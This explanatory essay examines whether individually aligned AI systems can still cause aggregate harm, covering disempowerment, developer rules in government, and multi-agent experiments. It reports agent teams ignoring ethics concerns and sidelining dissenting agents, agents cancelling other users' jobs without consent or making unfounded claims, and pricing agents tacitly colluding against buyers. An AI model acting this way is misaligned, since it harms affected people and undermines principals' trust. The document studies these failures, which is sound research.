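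Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. Many of the countries where companies are now introducing AI also have established courts, parliaments and tax offices, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Venezuela. In a forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader questioned the standard account of oil states, and a reply cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that economies and institutions shape each other. If so, strong institutions would help at the start, but long dependence on one source of revenue could still weaken them.

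The comparison with oil states may understate the problem, because an oil state still needs people. Saudi Arabia employs soldiers, teachers and engineers, many of them foreign, while a state with sufficiently capable AI might need few of them. But governments usually own their oil, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, often in another country. A government that depends on taxes from those companies has to consider what they want, so some of the leverage that citizens lose may pass to the companies instead of the state.

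*Token Taxes* recommends taxing AI use early, before governments stop needing their citizens, because voters will not lose their leverage overnight and could use it in the meantime to secure a legal claim to some of the profits.

### Whether owners and voters could keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, their profits still go to people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push these down to the cost of running the systems, because making more of them is cheap, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which films and books sell. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen, and there are few enough of these leaders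 to reach an agreement.

On this view, power would pass to a small group of owners and officials rather than to machines. The critique gives a rough guess that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Even if the critique is right about this, it would still be a serious aggregate harm if a few thousand people owned almost everything in a country and had no need of anyone else. On the critique's own account, this could happen without an elite trying to seize power, simply because its members let markets and competition take their course.

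One of the paper's authors replied that people can own or head something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that kings could spend, but today's king has almost no say over tax revenue. An AI system in a government department might likewise serve the department instead of the person nominally in charge. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. David Duvenaud, another author, gave a similar example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created.

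The kings are a doubtful precedent, as another participant in the online discussion pointed out. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, so their history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual loss, but they lost power to other people, which is what the critique predicts.

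Property is also less secure for someone who can't work. A clerk who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. Duvenaud worries about a small group of people with a legal claim to a vast machine economy that they neither run nor understand. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose that claim, and that people might keep a small share of the income forever.

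Consumers may not protect culture as well as the critique's author hopes, because what people want depends partly on the culture around them. The author answered that people would still own the systems that produce culture. But an owner might hold shares in a clickbait company and care only about the dividend.

The critique also tries to make the best case that gradual disempowerment could happen even with alignment solved. If customers prefer flattery, companies might stop selling truthful assistants and start to believe their own products, so nobody would get a clear warning. The critique finds this case more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because companies need truthful answers for work they can check and could keep a truthful model for their own use.

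Handing decisions to AI might also be an improvement. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and the critique argues that refusing to let well-aligned systems govern could be a grave mistake. It also favors leaving most of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since governments have responded slowly despite decades of warnings.

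Voters might respond sooner. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect human work, then find that competition with other countries prevents them. He also fears that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, governments would restrict the right to protest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. They show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Such conflict would make a smooth decline less likely, but citizens might still lose.

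Another commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence from *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the paper. The evidence will be hard to collect, because power can become concentrated without AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that wealthy and organised groups already have more influence than others, and argue only that AI could increase the difference. Researchers would have to separate AI's effects from those of lobbying, tax policy and mergers, much as studies of young people's jobs have to separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic.

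### Developers' rules in public offices

AI developers write rules (some developers call them a constitution) for how their models should behave, including what the models may help with and how they should handle disputed subjects. A government that buys a model also gets these rules. If health ministries in 30 countries used the same model to answer questions about assisted dying, its developer's view of a balanced answer would reach people in all 30 countries, including those whose parliaments had settled the question differently.

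Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare governments' dependence on AI models with older kinds of dependence. A government knows when other countries have cut its state off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, but an official who drafts policy with a model may not notice which options it leaves out. The model is already behaving exactly as its developer specified, so making it follow the developer's rules more closely would not solve the problem.

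A model can do what a ministry asks and still follow its developer's defaults wherever the ministry has given no instructions. If the ministry has asked for something different and the model doesn't comply, a critic could fairly object that the model is not directly aligned with its principal. Governments can often change a model's behaviour through instructions or further training, but many ministries will have no view on most of the questions a model has to settle, or no staff who could change its answers.

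Developers' rules can also restrain a government. A model that refuses to compile a list of protesters limits what a minister can do, but only by giving the developer a power that voters didn't grant. The public could write the rules instead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens did this. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with developers' rules, and showed less bias.

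A government would have less to fear from one developer's rules if it could easily switch to another supplier. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research in 2026, with backing from banks, venture capital and government agencies. Most countries cannot train a leading model themselves. Many also depend on a few foreign companies for chips and cloud computing, so a government that changed models might still rely on the same data centres.

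Open-weight models offer an alternative because their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that by March 2026 some of these models were approaching the performance of the best closed ones. A country could rewrite a model's rules for its own offices, and its neighbours could use the modified version too. Social media users never had this option because they could not run their own copy of the platform.

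Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three limits to this. Few companies make the necessary chips. Officials may still prefer closed models for their technical support and contractual guarantees. Someone still has to decide whose values a shared model should follow, so a small country might exchange an American company's rules for those of its largest neighbour. Open weights also make it easier for a would-be dictator to remove the refusals the developer built in.

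### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The study had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

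The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks, assuming that governments and companies took no further measures. The others were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of that chance was at least 10%.

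The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. Only five risks then stayed above 10%, including power centralisation as well as inequality and unemployment. The experts therefore seem to doubt that these steps would work well against either risk.

These figures are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not real-world frequencies. Small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The definition of catastrophe also covers outcomes of very different severity, since a $100 billion loss is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and a permanent global dictatorship would be far worse than most losses of that size. The study treats power centralisation as a single risk, so readers cannot tell from its ratings whether experts were more worried about a coup or a slow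 loss of leverage.

Across the 24 risks, the experts judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for acting. But developers and governments may gain from the power centralisation they would be relied on to limit.

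## Experiments on groups of agents

Experiments on AI agents can isolate effects that are hard to separate in data on jobs, beliefs and power. A researcher can give the same task to one agent and to a group of agents running the same model, then compare the results. This tests whether alignment composes, meaning that agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

A group can fail this test in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI agent that rents out a flat always warns new tenants about the damp. When five copies share the work, each leaves the warning to the others, and nobody warns the tenant. Each agent meets the standard alone but not in the group, so its individual alignment has failed under new conditions. In the second case, suppose two landlords in a village each have an agent that sets the rent. Each agent notices that when it cuts the rent the other does too,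 so both keep rents high and tenants pay more. Both agents still serve their landlords as well as before.

Only the rent example supports the claim that harm can occur even when no system fails. A developer could respond to the damp example by training agents to behave better in teams.

The experiments so far are small simulations, mostly with two to about fifty agents. They use different definitions of "aligned", and none first established that each agent was perfectly aligned.

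### Teams that lower their standards

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. In ten tasks, the agents were consultants writing a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each client's request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

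A second model measured the proposals' alignment by grading them against the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, working in a team lowered the ethics score by 0.48 in consulting, 0.15 in the sepsis task and 0.14 in the news task. Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the consulting gap. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also scored the single agents' work higher on ethics, at 0.72 to 0.38.

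The teams' transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split up the task, and an agent assigned only financial projections tended to think only about those. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the concerns, then left those agents off later emails.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5 it nearly vanished in consulting (0.045) and in the sepsis task (0.007), but it stayed the same in the news task, where single agents and teams improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-Mini struggled to follow the teamwork instructions. They conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", as Großmann also argues.

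In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause, using five Claude models and teams of one manager and eight programmers. In their version of the sepsis task, the agents had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

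Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower in teams than alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so the results don't show that more capable models generally do worse in teams. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

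Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers who had each written one part were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

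Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents. The news teams also came close to that level, except those using Opus 4.6, which still trailed by 8 points. In consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than a single agent.

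Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice between cost and safety as the aligned one. That seems reasonable when the alternative is sending people with sepsis home, but a hospital manager who cared mainly about the budget might have preferred the team's program. If the single agent's choice is the right standard, the teams fell short of it, and better organisation mostly corrected this. The experiments are therefore good evidence that developers should test teams, but they don't show what harm would remain if every agent kept to its standards.

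### Majorities that override a preference

Agents may also give up a preference because other agents disagree with it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration", or "cats" and "dogs". In a typical run, each of 50 agents held one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which of the two it wanted to support.

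The agents' choices fitted a formula that physicists use for magnets. Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The chance that an agent picks A is

½ × (1 + tanh(β × (*m* + *h*)))

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures how much it favours A.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks A 69% of the time, so A usually wins. But if 90% of the group already supports B, *m* is −0.8 and an agent picks A only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support A now, so the group stays with B even though every agent leans towards A. If *h* were 0.5, an agent would pick A 23% of the time, and support for A would grow until A won.

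De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. Groups running the model Gemma 3 27B could end up misaligned on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. On other pairs, the preference was strong enough to overcome an opposing majority. For example, Gemma agents always settled on renewable energy, even when most of the group began by supporting fossil fuels.

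This is a weak sense of "misaligned", since nobody is worse off when a group of agents settles on cats. The agents also had no principal, no memory and no chance to argue. But conformity would matter if an institution treated many agents' answers as independent opinions, since many of those answers could simply repeat the view of an early majority.

The researchers also added agents that never changed their position. In some cases, these agents flipped the group even when they numbered less than 10% of its size, and it stayed flipped after they left. An attacker could exploit this, but the argument about aggregate harm assumes that the systems resist manipulation.

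### One agent for each user

Members of a team can share a safety lead because they work for the same principal, but agents that belong to different people may have no one in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had an agent with a single agent that served everyone. The study used up to five models and 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a software release queue, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. It measured how well the group did overall and did not score alignment.

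The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

| What users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Release queue | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

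In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Some agents helped their own users in ways that hurt other people. In the computing budget experiment, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But groups in which this happened usually finished more valuable work, so these actions don't explain the groups' low totals.

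Other agents failed their own users. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, another agent had almost always sent the special request, but the agent that completed the purchase had often not read it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 groups honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

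*Worse Together* is mixed evidence for the claim about aligned systems, because an agent that does nothing or makes things up is not serving its principal faithfully. The comparison also changes whom the agents serve. A single agent serving everyone can drop one user's job to finish a more valuable one, but a user whose own agent did this might reasonably complain.

Separate agents sometimes did as well as a single agent, or better. When each clinic patient gave all the details in one call, separate GPT-5.6-terra agents succeeded 89.6% of the time, against 89.9% for one agent serving everyone. Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and 70% when they could. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what relatives reported raised the Opus 5 groups to 95%. The single Opus 5 agent reached 84%, but without those instructions.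 Paliskara and colleagues also note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

A group can also fall short because its members are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine agents in a group the same number. Across all the groups, Sol agents chose each option about equally often whether the numbers were the same or different. The different numbers helped because they spread the choices more evenly within each group. As with the household batteries that all charge at 2 a.m., the problem was that too many agents made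 the same choice, which can happen without any agent lowering its standards.

### Sellers' agents and higher prices

Price-setting provides the cleanest evidence, because each agent has one principal with one clear goal and usually serves it well. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) traces the research to a 2020 study by Calvano and others, in which simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price. Those algorithms needed extensive training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language models can also arrive at such prices without that training.

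In the main experiment, two agents set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions made the seller's long-run profit the top priority and contained nothing about cooperating with the rival. The agents could not send messages.

If each firm chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47 and earn about 22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But when both charge 1.92, either firm can cut its price to 1.65 and earn about 41 that round, while the other's profit falls to about 20. The other firm then has a reason to cut too. Prices stay high only if each agent expects that the gain from a cut won't last.

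Fish and colleagues first tested GPT-4, whose agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, its agents charged 1.79 on average, 22% above the competitive price, and earned about 27 each. Sellers gain only part of what buyers lose. If both firms charged exactly 1.79, they would sell 82 units per round instead of 94, so some buyers willing to pay more than the product cost to make would go without it.

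The plans that the agents wrote between rounds help explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the agent's next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount.

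Small changes to the instructions also affected prices. Agents charged less when told that a lower price usually sells more, though they still charged more than the competitive price. A merchant would have little reason to expect the wording to have this effect. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the wording would lead a seller to collude, it said no. They point out that several merchants could use such agents in good faith and all end up overcharging their customers.

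Even if an aligned agent would not do anything its seller considered illegal, these agents could still count as aligned. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between rivals, and they never made one. Fish and colleagues mention another experiment, by Andon Labs, in which models could communicate and used this to collude. That is a weaker example, because a merchant who wanted to obey the law could fairly call such an agent misaligned.

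Both sellers gain here, unlike the thousand groups that commented on a rule. Buyers bear the harm, so neither seller has a reason to replace its agent.

Agents can also limit competition without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves.

But high prices are not inevitable. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They varied the number of sellers and how similar the sellers' agents were. They instructed "patient" agents to consider future profits.

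| Sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents running models of different sizes | 21% |

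Five sellers are still few for many markets, so these results suggest that the problem is most serious in markets with few firms. Differences between the agents usually helped buyers, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two agents had different instructions, so variety does not fully protect buyers. In a check with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

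How a seller uses the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical products, where all buyers choose the cheaper one and competition should be fierce. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Most of the older learning algorithms in the study also ended up there.

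All these markets are much simpler than real ones, and language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce much real sales data. The best field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. According to a study cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

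## Whether this is a failure of alignment, safety or security

When margins rose at the German petrol stations, nobody had hacked the pricing software, there had been no accident, and each owner got what they wanted. The stronger version of the claim about aggregate harm is that such cases expose a defect in the ideas of alignment, safety and security themselves.

The concepts of alignment and security aren't defective just because they don't cover aggregate harms. But it would be a mistake to rely on them to prevent those harms, just as it would be a mistake to leave the door unlocked because the house has a smoke alarm.

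### Security without an attacker

A security engineer asks who might attack a system, what they want and what they could do. If a thousand groups use AI assistants to write comments on a proposed rule, and the agency can't read them all, there is no attacker for her to identify. Every group has a right to comment and means what it writes, and no assistant leaks secrets or takes orders from a stranger.

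Some of her tools would help anyway. A ticket website can crash because criminals flood it with fake requests or because too many fans try to buy tickets at once, and limiting requests per visitor helps with both. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Whether this was an attack depends on what the activists wanted, but the county lost the staff time either way. Defining security to exclude overload from honest requests therefore does little harm, unless a government treats security as the whole of its work on AI risk.

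Two governments moved in that direction in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's announcement listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Neither government listed lost jobs, narrower opinion or citizens' loss of leverage. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the British institute's earlier account of its work, which included "future societal harms" such as AI's influence on democracy.

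### How far to stretch safety

In engineering, a system is safe if it does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm. Fearnley and Habli take this definition from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial electronics. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and industries differ in what risk they consider acceptable. The definition covers harm to human health, property and the environment.

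By the traditional definition of safety, most of the harms at issue are not safety failures. An insurance clerk who loses her job has not been injured, and her property has not been damaged. But the definition restricts only the kind of harm, so a failure caused by many machines together can still count. If 100,000 home batteries all charge at 2 a.m. and black out a hospital, that is a safety failure even though every battery works.

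Researchers and officials have since expanded AI safety to cover more kinds of harm. Fearnley and Habli call this *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied it to new settings, such as offices, and to milder acts, such as single or unintended ones. AI safety has likewise come to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit also listed disruption to labour markets.

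Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and costs of this but do not say whether it is good overall. One benefit concerns the *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry pioneered safety cases more than sixty years ago. When "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to state which harms it considered, how far it reduced them and for whom.

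If "safety" covers everything, nobody has a clear job. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries. Fearnley and Habli also cite a warning about "safetywashing", where a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

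If the company behind the groups' writing assistant had to make a safety case that covered floods of comments, it could show that the assistant writes honestly and refuses to impersonate people. But to show that the assistant wouldn't overwhelm an agency, the company would also need to know how many groups will use it, how many comments each will send and how many officials will read them, none of which it controls. Widening the list of harms doesn't help much if developers still assess one model at a time.

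Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this way of assessing safety is the real mistake. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email never sees, so the model could prevent phishing only by refusing to write emails. They recommend putting most defences outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail. They think people cling to the idea of a safe model because it simplifies accountability by making companies liable only if their guarantees fail.

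Their essay is mainly about misuse, but the argument applies more strongly to aggregate harm. A model handling a phishing email doesn't know what is behind the link, but the criminal does. When the text is a comment on a rule, even a model that knew everything about the group that sent it could find nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that neither kind should be ruled out in advance. Homogenization supports the reply, because a developer can train one model to give more varied answers. But if people use writing assistants to send an agency more text than its staff can read, no similar change to the assistant would give the staff more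 time.

### The loyal assistant

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, deliberately excludes aggregate harm from alignment. He compares an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. She may misjudge what that is and still count as aligned, because the problem is getting her to try to do the right thing, not working out which thing is right. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this *intent alignment*. He prefers the narrow definition partly because wider ones include problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

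There is a good case for defining alignment narrowly. Lawyers who fight hard for every client add to a court's backlog, but a government would clear it by appointing more judges or simplifying procedure, not by making lawyers less loyal. A narrow definition also gives a group a useful test of whether its assistant is working for the group. On this view, job losses and overwhelmed agencies may be serious problems, but they are not failures of alignment.

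In practice, harms from AI systems that are individually aligned and secure may go unaddressed because each organization leaves them to another. Google DeepMind's safety plan puts structural risks out of scope, and the renamed government institutes concentrate on attackers. Each may be right that these harms fall outside its own field. Redefining alignment would not by itself solve the problem, which lies in how the work is divided.

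### Alignment with whom

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks the gap is in the concept of alignment itself. He argues that a system is only ever aligned relative to somebody, and only to some degree. He describes three ways a system can be misaligned: its formal objective may not capture what people want, people may be unable to see or check what it is doing, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one does not fix the others, so an insurer's claims system could have a perfect objective and complete transparency and still be misaligned relative to the clerks it replaces.

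LaCroix uses "principal" to mean anyone a system affects, including the people it acts for. Economists would object that the clerks never delegated anything to the system. But his usage makes it harder for a company to call a product "aligned" without saying with whom.

Aligning a system with everyone would not solve the problem, because people disagree. Suppose each person would accept 80% of the rules that a system might follow, and their objections are unrelated. Ten people would all accept only about 11% of the rules, and 50 people would all accept only about one in 70,000. Real people's values overlap more than this, but LaCroix concludes that any values shared by all humanity would be too abstract to guide a system. He expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and reach more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because it had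 one well-defined task and few people had conflicting interests in it.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), as summarised by Großmann, accept that people's values conflict and propose aligning AI with principles from a fair process. For example, insurers and clerks who disagree about automation might still agree on a procedure for deciding what a company owes the people it replaces. Großmann replies that this moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the change may still be progress, since people often accept a court's procedure without sharing the judge's values.

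LaCroix's question fits displacement and power well, because one side gains what another loses. It fits the thousand groups less well. All of them would be better off if everyone sent fewer comments, so they don't disagree about floods, but no group can get everyone to send fewer on its own.

### Whether aligned systems would bargain the harms away

If people are heading for an outcome that none of them wants, capable assistants might foresee it and help them agree on a better one. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often settle an externality by bargaining. If the sleep a neighbour loses to a café's music is worth more than the custom the music brings in, the two can agree on a price for turning it down, provided each side's rights are clear. With thousands of people, finding everyone, negotiating and enforcing the deal is usually too expensive.

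In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that AI agents could do this bargaining for people. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also imagines agents that faithfully represent people and cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, expects the agents to dramatically cut the costs of making deals. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that near-term AI could help groups find deals that benefit everyone and hold each other to account.

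The thousand groups are a good test because an agreement to send fewer comments would clearly benefit them all. Officials read 5.5 comments from each group when every group sends 100, but they would read all 10 if every group sent 10. A thousand assistants could discover this and draft an agreement within seconds.

Without enforcement, though, each group would still gain by breaking the agreement and sending 100 comments. Once 84 groups cheat, officials read fewer than 5.5 comments from each group that kept the agreement, which leaves it worse off than if everybody had sent 100.

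The other groups could pay a would-be cheat to hold back. With its 90 extra comments, it would gain 89 readings and the others would lose about 94 in total, so a payment worth between 89 and 94 readings would benefit both sides. But every group can make the same threat. Paying all thousand to hold back would take payments worth 89,000 readings, and there are only 10,000 to share.

The groups could instead agree that if anyone cheats on one rule, everyone will send 100 comments on every later rule. A group that cheats gains 89 readings once and then loses 4.5 on each later rule, so the threat deters only groups that expect to comment on at least 20 more rules. One careless group could also end the agreement for everyone.

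Bargaining works much better if the agency gives each group an allowance of ten comments and lets groups trade them. The total stays at 10,000, so officials can read everything, and a group with a lot at stake can buy allowances from groups with little to say. But the agency has to work out who belongs to which group and refuse any comment over the limit. The limit prevents the flood, and bargaining only improves how groups share the space. The richest groups would also buy the most attention. A reader of Krier's essay raised similar worries on the Cosmos Institute's site: stronger agents could cheat the payment system, enforcers could take bribes, and the rich would have the best agents.

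Better bargaining can create harm when some of the people affected take no part in it. The pricing agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, and agents that were better at reaching deals might keep them high more reliably, at the buyers' expense. People also need something to bargain with, and welfare officers whose ministry no longer needs them have little, so this remedy is weakest for the people who have lost the most power.

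Warnings have a similar limit. An honest assistant could warn a group that a flood of comments is coming, but would still have to advise it to send 100 comments. The same warning is far more useful to the agency, which can change the rules for everyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case in Taiwan in 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread on social media. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and AI combined their proposals the same day. A later law made platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met, and the timing of the fall does not prove that the law caused it. Still, the case suggests that AI can help people reach agreement when a government is ready to enforce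 the result.

Krier does not claim that loyal agents make other safeguards unnecessary. A paper he co-wrote argues that general intelligence might first appear in groups of cooperating agents and that such groups need their own safeguards (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*, 2025).

### Why alignment would have to start again at each level

Großmann argues that alignment cannot be enough, however well developers do it. A developer may show that a model meets an agreed specification, but the model may behave differently once it joins a team, as some experiments found. Even if the developer aligns the team too, the team still has to deal with other teams, customers and courts, which all react to it. Alignment at one level does not guarantee alignment at the next, so somebody has to establish it again each time. He sees the separate notion of "collective alignment"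 as an admission of this, because nobody would need it if the first guarantee had carried over.

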